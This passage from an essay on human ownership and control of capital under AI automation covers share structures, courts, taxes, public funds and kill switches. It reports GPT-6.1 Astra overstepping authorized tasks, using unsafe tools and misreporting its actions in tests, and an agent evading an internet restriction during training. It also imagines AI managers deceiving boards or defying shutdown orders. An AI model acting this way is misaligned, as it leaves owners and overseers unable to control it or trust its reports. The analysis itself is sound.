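At some leading AI companies, ordinary shareholders cannot elect such directors even if all of them agree. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the share structure in Anthropic's October filing. The public can buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which has no right to dividends but carries 50.1 percent of the votes. The founders control those votes jointly (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), and a majority of them, meaning any four, can decide how to cast them.

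Another single share lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the board. Amazon, Google and other business partners hold shares that have no vote except where the law requires one. The founders' ordinary shares give each of them a further 1.6 percent of the votes after the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. All other shareholders together therefore have about 39 percent. Anthropic told investors that Class A holders would generally be unable to affect any outcome, "regardless of how they vote".

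If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders' share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's right to choose directors has no end date.

At SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, Class A shares have one vote each, while Class B shares have ten and elect a majority of the board, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the prospectus put Elon Musk's voting power at 85 percent. A group of fund overseers had objected to a plan that they thought would give him 79 percent of the votes with 42 percent of the equity. Only Class B holders can remove Musk, and he controls their votes. The overseers pointed out that he could therefore lose his job only by voting against himself, according to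 a later article in Fortune (2026).

OpenAI filed its IPO paperwork confidentially, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026), so investors could not yet see how many votes its shares would carry. Founders' shares at Alphabet and Meta have long carried ten votes each. Microsoft and Nvidia give every ordinary share one vote, so an AI company does not need unequal voting rights to raise large sums.

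But such shares are becoming more common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. The extra votes need not have caused the higher returns, since founders may be able to keep those votes because their companies already look promising. Still, investors can do well from companies they cannot direct, which supports the premise that shareholders will be paid but not the premise that they will be in command.

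Meta's shareholders have already been in a dispute similar to the one over the chemical plant. They noticed a problem early but could not make the company act on it. Activists raised policies on children's safety at its annual meetings for years, and the company resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

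Unequal voting rights take control away from most shareholders but leave it with humans. Four founders who know their company well might command its AI managers more effectively than millions of index investors could. But those managers would then have only four people to persuade or deceive.

### From the boardroom to the plant

Even if shareholders elected a board that wanted to close a plant, the AI managers could respond with a 2,000-page study concluding that closure would cut off supplies to hospitals. The study might be right, but no director could check it unaided. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and experts. If courts extended that protection to AI advice, a director would take less legal risk by following the managers than by overruling them.

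If the board insisted, the AI staff would have to carry out the instruction as given and report honestly on what they had done, and developers cannot yet count on either. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

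Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model also used outside tools when doing so was unsafe. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that it had become better at completing complex tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to build an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its permitted scope.

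OpenAI could test the model repeatedly, inspect its work, retrain it and refuse to release it. Shareholders can do none of this and depend on funds, votes and boards to pass on their wishes. If OpenAI could not make the model stay reliably within its instructions, shareholders have no reason to assume that AI staff will do so.

The comparison has other limits. OpenAI noticed the fault and withheld the model, so it kept control. The reports describe a model that pursued its users' tasks too eagerly, not one that worked against its owners. An overeager AI manager might readily close the plant, then close two others without being asked. The published accounts also give no figures for how often the model overstepped, and OpenAI may correct the fault in later versions. But OpenAI could wait because it had older models in service, whereas a board would have to deal with AI managers already running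 the company.

Owners would also have to react in time. In a separate incident that September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access, and the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes. According to Mint, the training run ended about two and a half hours later. If AI staff worked a hundred times as fast as people, they could do more in that time than a person could do in ten days of working around the clock. Between monthly board meetings, they could do about eight years of such work.

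Directors can partly make up for their slowness by setting limits in advance. For example, they could require a human signature before the plant starts a new process, and the AI staff would have to wait however fast they worked. This protects the owners only against actions the directors thought to restrict, and only if the staff cannot get around the restriction.

### When the staff refuse

If the plant kept running after the board ordered it closed, the board could go to court. Judges would have good reason to uphold its authority over the company's property, although they are reluctant to second-guess honest business decisions and would not normally close a plant just because shareholders disliked it. The judge would not need to understand the chemistry, since anyone can see whether a plant is running. An order to make the plant safe would be much harder to enforce, because somebody would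 have to judge whether the AI staff had complied.

When someone defies a court order, courts usually fine or jail the people responsible. AI managers are not people in law and own nothing, so a judge could fine only the company, and the shareholders who won the case would bear the cost. The judge could instead order a bank to freeze the company's accounts, a power company to cut off its electricity, or the police to enter its plant. If AI systems ran the bank, the power company and the police, these orders would work only if those systems obeyed the court when the company's managers did not.

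A small shareholder might not be able to take a dispute to court. According to New Space Economy (2026), SpaceX investors must take disputes to private arbitration and cannot bring class actions, in which many people with the same complaint sue together. They need $1 million of shares or 3 percent of the company to submit a proposal, and the company's rules also restrict lawsuits against its directors and officers. The woman with the index fund would have to rely on the fund to act for her.

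Even if shareholders won in court, the ruling could come too late to help them. If a case took six months and the economy doubled every month, the economy would be 64 times as large when the judge ruled. By then, the managers could have built dozens of similar plants. Courts can issue temporary orders within days, and AI assistance might speed up full trials. But a judge who let an AI system decide the case would again be relying on a more capable agent.

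### Proving who the owners are

A court can protect an owner only if she can show what she owns. A 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong argues that ordinary investors have relied on three features of public markets: capital tends to gain value, investors know enough to make sensible choices, and they can defend their stake. Its author expects the first two to survive powerful AI, since investors would still know to buy and hold a broad range of shares. But they could lose the ability to defend their stake if AI systems could fake every kind of digital record.

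The essay illustrates this with an investor whose home network is infected with malware. Her broker's website shows her Nvidia shares as worthless. When she looks for an explanation, the malware generates news reports and videos in which her favourite commentators describe the company's collapse. Some of her colleagues have seen the same news, while others think the company is doing better than ever. She calls the police but suspects the voice on the line is fake too. She cannot tell whether she has lost anything, so she does not know whether to sue.

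The author thinks owners are more likely to lose their stakes through legal manoeuvres they cannot follow. For example, a company's majority shareholders might arrange to sell it cheaply to another company they had invested in. A company might also hire its most important investors and pay them large salaries in place of dividends, leaving nothing for the other shareholders. Laws protecting minority shareholders forbid much of this, but someone has to notice a violation before anyone can enforce them.

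Falsifying what an investor sees on her screen would not change the records of who owns the shares. In the United States, an index fund's shares usually appear in the accounts of a custodian bank, which has its own account at a central depository. The investor could check her holdings by visiting the fund's office or asking for a paper statement. To remove her from the system, an attacker would have to alter matching records at several institutions, along with their backups. This would be much harder than deceiving her, unless the same AI system kept all the records.

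The author also thinks that trustworthy institutions could survive even if digital records became worthless. An extreme example is a news organisation that checks events by satellite, carves its headlines into stone and delivers the blocks to subscribers. But the author adds that an enemy could open identical shops full of false blocks, so investors would still need to know which institution to trust. The author concludes that people cannot rely on shares in the very long term without AI systems that listen to them.

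### Markets, specialists and AI advisers

People who know little about business already own complicated companies. A retired teacher with shares in a drug maker cannot judge its chemistry, but auditors check its accounts, regulators examine its medicines and lawyers can sue on her behalf. American shares gained value through most of the twentieth century, including long after Berle and Means described how little control shareholders had. This is good evidence that owners can prosper without understanding what they own.

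It is weaker evidence that they can direct it, because those specialists were about as capable as the managers they watched and did not all depend on the same source of advice. Under full automation, AI systems would do most of the specialists' work. The teacher would be safe if those systems were loyal to her or to the law, but she could not secure that loyalty just by owning shares.

Dissatisfied owners can also sell. When many do so, the share price falls, which hurts managers who own shares and makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. The lower price may attract a takeover. If a badly run company is worth $100 billion and better managers could make it worth $130 billion, a buyer can acquire a majority of the shares, replace the managers and keep part of the difference. Managers who fear a takeover have a reason to treat shareholders well, even those who never vote.

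A buyer can take over a company only if enough votes are for sale. *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* (UA.News) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its structure could hinder unwanted mergers, offers to buy out shareholders and attempts to remove directors. A low share price also matters less to a company that has already raised its money. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its offering and a simultaneous private sale, and later trades between investors did not change the amount it raised, as Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

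For humanity as a whole, selling is even less useful. If one person sells shares in the chemical company to another, humans still own the shares and the plant stays open. If people sell to AI systems, they give up the votes along with the shares. A mass sale would work only if it lowered the share price and the managers cared about that. AI managers might not care if they owned no shares and the company funded its own growth.

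An AI adviser could read every report the chemical company published, compare them with outside measurements and explain the result to its client in a page. It could also vote in thousands of companies as she wished, if funds passed the votes on to her. This would remove much of the ignorance that Millidge describes and most of the expense that discourages index funds from monitoring.

Some obstacles would remain even with an adviser. Shareholders still could not outvote founders who hold a majority, and the adviser might share the AI managers' blind spots. The adviser also could not make the AI staff obey. If the staff ignored the shareholders, the board and the judge, someone who still answered to people would need the ability to cut off the plant's power.

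## Which humans would hold the share, and proposals to secure it

Humans as a group could keep a constant share of all wealth, and full control over it, while most people owned almost nothing. If 1,000 people owned the American stock market in the proportions Trammell gives for 2023, the richest ten would hold 54 percent of the shares, the next 90 would hold 39 percent, and the poorest 500 would together hold 1 percent. If every share carried one vote and everyone held the same mix of companies, the richest ten could outvote the other 990 in every shareholder vote.

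Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient. For wealth, it is the average difference in wealth between two randomly chosen people, divided by twice the average wealth. It is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. If a quarter of the population split all the wealth equally and everyone else had none, the coefficient would be 0.75.

The actual American figure for wealth is also about 0.75, according to Trammell. The figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so keeping a constant share would do nothing for them.

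Under full automation, nearly all income would come from capital, so income would become about as unequal as wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the American Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell expects the American figure to be even higher than 0.75, because poorer people hold much of their wealth in their homes, while companies would gain most from automation.

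The gap could keep widening even if humans continued to own all the shares. If the ten largest shareholders' holdings grew 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, their part of the market would rise from 54 percent to 76 percent in 50 years and 90 percent in a century.

Poor countries might also stop catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years they have, on average, grown faster by giving their workers better equipment and methods. Trammell expects that once machines can replace those workers, each country's income per person will stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person it starts with. Natural resources would help some countries, but income from those resources is only about 5 percent of the world's total.

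### Taxing capital

Trammell's main remedy is a worldwide tax on capital, at rates that rise steeply with a person's wealth. A tax on spending would narrow the gap in living standards, but rich people could delay spending until a later government cut the rate, and they would still own their capital in the meantime. Trammell wants to spread ownership because he expects it to bring power. He also thinks redistribution would be easier to justify once the promise of a fortune was no longer needed to make people work hard.

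The tax would have to be worldwide because owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, and one raises its tax, so she puts all her new investment into the other. At a return of 5 percent a year, the second country would have twice as much of her capital as the first in around a decade, but at 100 percent it would take less than a year. Automated factories could also operate where there are no skilled workers, perhaps even at sea or in space, where no country collects taxes. A tax haven might then grow stronger than the countries trying to punish it.

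Trammell accepts that the tax would slow growth, and more than it would today. If an economy reinvests everything at a return of 30 percent, it grows about 190-fold in 20 years. If a tax takes a third of the return and the recipients spend it, the economy grows only about 38-fold. If the recipients saved the money instead, they would prevent much of this loss.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that workers would end up paying a tax on investment returns. Suppose savers refuse to invest for less than 4 percent a year after tax. If the government takes half of the return, a machine must earn 8 percent before anyone will pay for it. Companies then build fewer machines, so workers have less equipment and their wages fall, while savers still receive their 4 percent. Even a worldwide tax does not solve this, because people can spend their money instead of saving it.

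Albrecht adds that if capital multiplies as readily as Trammell expects, it will also shrink readily under a tax. He also doubts that labour's share would reach zero. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year as better hardware appears, and savers want a 3 percent return on top of that, new capital must earn 33 percent a year for investment to continue. If the return fell below that, accumulation would stop while workers still earned part of the income.

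His objection to the tax matters most during the transition, which could last decades. Under full automation, there would be hardly any wages left for the tax to reduce, and the government could use the revenue to support people. Zvi similarly questions why Albrecht asks how easily capital can replace labour when discussing a world where capital has already replaced it.

Other economists would tax something else. Tom Holden prefers a tax on consumption, and Basil Halperin suggests taxing either consumption or something in fixed supply, such as land. Trammell agreed in January 2026 that a flat consumption tax, paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving in a fully automated economy, because the rate is the same whenever people spend. But the tax would only slow the concentration of capital. A tax on natural resources could raise at most what the resources earn, about 5 percent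 of income today.

A consumption tax would also do little about AI-held wealth. Zvi points out that AI systems do not consume in the usual sense, so humans would pay nearly all of the tax. A tax on capital could slow the growth of AI-held wealth and so protect the premise of equal growth, if governments could still collect it.

Trammell would tax large inheritances especially heavily. People tend to care less about money for their heirs than about money for themselves, and about half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. An inheritance tax should therefore do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital. Zvi replies that very rich people in such a future might not die.

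### Gifts and basic income

Governments would still have to decide what to do with the money. Trammell and Ho rank five ways of supporting people by how much control over capital each would give them. Philanthropy gives them the least. Owners might keep making an annual gift to everyone else because they happened to have made giving a condition of cooperating with one another. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this arrangement, since a single shock could end it.

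Some AI companies and their founders have nevertheless promised large gifts. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund if stockholders approved. Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* reports that the board could add another 2 percent each time the company's value rose by half above a baseline that Anthropic had not yet disclosed. The fund might give money to charities or directly to particular groups of people. The founders have also pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’*.

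If Anthropic were worth $1.1 trillion, 5 percent of it would be about $55 billion, or $160 per American. Recipients would have no claim to this money if the company chose to spend it differently. Philanthropy can therefore substitute for the premise of payment only while donors wish to give, and it does not secure the other four premises.

A universal basic income would make the payment a legal duty of the state. If the law set the payment as a percentage of output, it would grow with the economy and include income from new companies, as long as they paid tax. This would substitute for equal growth, access and payment, even for people who owned nothing. In an economy that had grown a thousandfold, 1 percent of output, divided equally, would give each person ten times today's average income if the population stayed the same.

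Recipients' title would remain weak because they would own no capital, and a legislature could repeal the law once it no longer needed their work or support. Their command would also remain weak because they could influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them.

People could use a basic income to buy shares, but Trammell and Ho see several reasons for a government to provide capital instead. People used to living on wages might save too little. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone from a few owners with private armies of drones, much as the American Founders thought widespread gun ownership protected people from the state. And a large fund can invest and vote more cheaply than millions of small savers.

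### Public funds that own shares

A sovereign wealth fund is a government-owned investment fund. It receives dividends even from companies that move abroad, and it gives the government shareholder votes in addition to its power to make laws. Norway's fund manages more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per citizen, according to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026). It owns more than 2 percent of all European shares, which makes it the largest investor in that market.

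Norway spends its fund's returns on public services. Hill and Menke note in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that the fund now contributes more to the national budget than oil does. The government's guideline is to spend about 3 percent of the fund each year. If a fund did this without new deposits, then by the earlier arithmetic, its size relative to an owner that earned the same return and spent nothing would fall to 22 percent of its starting level after 50 years.

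Norway's sovereign wealth fund can vote its shares, but its votes rarely give it control of a company. In November 2025 the fund, which owned about 1 percent of Tesla, voted against a pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth about $1 trillion. The package passed with more than 75 percent of the votes cast.

Alaska's fund, which began with oil money in 1976, held more than $80 billion in 2025 and paid each eligible resident a $1,000 dividend that year. But residents do not own the fund. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend. The next year, the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no right to the payment unless the legislature set the money aside and the governor did not veto it.

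In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger fund. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require the biggest AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their equity, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). A seven-member commission would oversee the fund, and the government would receive voting rights and board seats. The fund would pay money directly to the public and, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), could also pay for housing and other public needs. Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) puts the fund at $7 trillion.

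OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that six companies each give the government 5 percent of their shares, worth about $800 billion in total. Hill and Menke object that Altman's fund would eventually run out. If the government sold a tenth of the original shares each year while their price rose 10 percent a year, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over a decade and have no shares left. They want a permanent fund that spends only part of its returns.

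| Fund | Size | Amount per citizen | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | about $2.2 trillion | about $390,000 | operating |
| Alaska | over $80 billion (2025) | over $100,000 | operating |
| Sanders's plan | about $7 trillion | about $20,600 | proposed |
| Altman's plan | about $800 billion | about $2,400 | proposed |

If the Sanders fund paid out 4 percent of its value each year, every American would receive about $820, less than Alaska paid in 2025. The payment would grow if AI companies grew, but at first it could not replace a wage.

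President Donald Trump has also supported public stakes in AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that in June Trump described making the public partners in the AI revolution. Zuckerman reports economists' warning that the American government would have to borrow to build a fund because it runs a deficit. Sanders's plan avoids this borrowing because companies would pay in shares.

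Without a statutory fund, the government has been acquiring stakes one deal at a time. The Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts 41 companies, mostly outside AI, although 22 of the deals had only been announced. The article raises the question of who would win a military contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. A government that owned half of an AI company would have a similar conflict of interest, because stopping a dangerous product would reduce the value of its shares.

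A public fund can give people access to investments they could not make alone, since private companies may sell stakes to a large fund that they would not offer to small savers. It can also strengthen people's control over companies by casting millions of votes together. But citizens would depend on the government for both their payments and their ownership rights. The Sanders bill would also weaken the ownership rights of existing shareholders. The woman with the index fund would lose half of her stake in the AI companies covered by the bill and in return get a citizen's interest in the public fund, but she could not sell that interest. IANS notes that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional.

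### Capital in people's own hands

Universal basic capital would give people assets of their own, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies. They would receive the dividends and vote without going through the state, and a government that wanted the capital back would have to take it from millions of owners. People would hold legal title to the shares and, through them, a stake in whatever the shares covered at the start.

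The danger is that people would sell. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, which they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply when inflation was high, and company managers and a small number of investors ended up with much of the country's industry. To prevent this, Trammell and Ho suggest a government might restrict sales. It could also let people spend the dividends but not the capital.

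Musk has proposed a very small version of this idea. According to Mint's *Safety net cue*, he said in October 2026 that he intended to give every child in America one SpaceX share in 2027. The children would have no effective say in the company, since Musk controls about 85 percent of the votes. In Britain, Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* proposes a National AI Dividend Fund, which would use its dividends to fund a savings account for every young person.

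Under basic capital, people's holdings could still grow more slowly than those of AI systems if people spend their dividends while AI systems reinvest theirs. Shareholders would also still depend on managers to pay them, and millions of small shareholders would have as little reason to study a company as index investors do now. People could pool their votes in a fund, but then they would have to trust whoever ran it.

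### Machines that owners can switch off

Trammell and Ho's last option would give people physical control of their capital. The government would transfer equipment and buildings to citizens, along with devices for directing, stopping or destroying this property. If managers ignored a vote to close a chemical plant, its owners could turn it off themselves. Owners could also put pressure on a government or company by withholding their machines, as workers can now by withholding their labour.

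This option addresses command most directly. It would also give managers and governments a reason to respect owners' title and pay them, because they would otherwise lose the use of the machines. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the idea may sound cartoonish and that putting destructive devices in critical infrastructure could be extremely dangerous. If a million people held switches and each had a 0.1 percent chance per year of using one by mistake or out of spite, there would be about 1,000 shutdowns a year.

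The switches would also have to cover new capital. If the stock of machines doubled ten times and nobody fitted switches to the new ones, the old switches would cover only about 0.1 percent of the total. Equal growth and access would therefore remain unprotected unless people also received a share of the new machines.

Trammell's essay similarly suggests that people could keep political power if they remained able to cause destruction. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in the comments that biological weapons mostly threaten humans, so they would give people little leverage over a state that ran on machines. If the threat did work, he added, the state would have reason to want fewer people living freely. Switches avoid the first problem because they stop machines, but not the second, since a state that feared the switches would try to remove them.

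### Keeping AI systems from supporting themselves

Beren Millidge, who compared humanity to the landed aristocracy, wants to prevent AI systems from becoming independent owners. He wants to stop AI populations from developing if they can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. People could still use AI agents for limited tasks, such as running a business process or organising an event, but only humans would pursue long-term plans of their own. Regulators could require a person to approve important decisions or ensure that people can audit an AI system's work.

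If this policy succeeded, no AI-held wealth could outgrow human wealth, so it would no longer matter whether the wealth of humans and AI systems grew at the same rate. Humans would also find it easier to keep command, because AI systems limited to short tasks could not run a company for years without human direction. The policy would do nothing about inequality among humans.

The rule's main drawback is that human planning would again limit what the economy could produce. One of Millidge's readers expected companies to want independent AI agents anyway, for the same reason they value employees who can pursue long-term goals. A country that followed the rule might fall behind one that did not. If two economies started at the same size and grew by 20 and 30 percent a year, the slower one would produce about a sixth of their combined output after 20 years.

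Millidge does not expect the limits to hold forever. He thinks some AI systems will eventually escape human control, and hopes that by then humans and loyal AI systems will be able to stop those that escape from gaining much power. In the longer run, he wants people to merge with AI systems to keep up with them. Another reader thought no ban would be needed if people could build competitive, loyal AI systems, because these would work to enrich their human owners.

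### Whether a smaller share would matter

These proposals have drawbacks, and people disagree about whether protecting the human share justifies them. Zvi would gladly accept a future in which somebody else owned whole galaxies, provided that he had a thousand times his present wealth, he and the people he loved did not age, and the political order was stable enough for him to enjoy this in peace. He also cites a review of many studies which found that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being or mental health.

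The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century* with Trammell, disagrees. According to Zvi, Patel thinks it would be hard to justify the heirs of Google co-founder Larry Page owning galaxies, even if everyone else could make $10 million a year.

Zvi is more persuaded by the argument that great wealth turns into political power. This matters for his condition because if a few owners could control the government, everyone else would keep their fortunes only with those owners' consent. One of his readers argued that extreme inequality also weakens the social trust on which property rights depend. So even someone who cares only about comfort may need a substantial share of political power, though not necessarily an equal share of wealth.

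Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, where Assadi works, questions whether humans should try to keep most of the power. He distinguishes a violent loss of control from a peaceful one, in which humans' share of wealth and influence falls but they stay safe and may grow richer. He thinks many aristocrats benefited from industrialisation in this way, even as their class became less important.

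Barnett's moral argument compares AI systems to children. People let children grow up, gain legal freedom and become powerful, although this reduces the older generation's influence. If an AI system had the kind of mind that deserves freedom, he sees no reason to deny it the same chance just because it is not biological. He asks readers to imagine parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them and forcibly rewrite its preferences if it wants anything else. Most people would be horrified, and he thinks some plans for controlling AI systems are uncomfortably similar.

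Barnett accepts that people should extend freedoms to AI systems cautiously, since nobody has much experience of how these systems would behave. His argument assumes that advanced AI systems will have rich preferences and probably conscious experiences. If they have neither, giving them most of the world's wealth would benefit nobody.

One critic asked whether Barnett was proposing to surrender to whoever took over, and if so, whether he would hand over all his belongings. More seriously, the critic argued that even if humans learn to value AI systems, the AI systems may not value humans. A peaceful transfer of power would then leave people unable to defend themselves if it stopped being peaceful.

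The fraction matters to Christiano for a separate reason. He cares what happens to the resources that humans do not own. If humans kept 1 percent of an economy that had grown a thousandfold, they would be ten times as rich as when they owned everything. Zvi could be satisfied with that if the 1 percent were secure, and Barnett could welcome it if the AI systems lived worthwhile lives. But humans would no longer own the other 99 percent, which would be a loss to anyone who wanted human values to guide most of the future.
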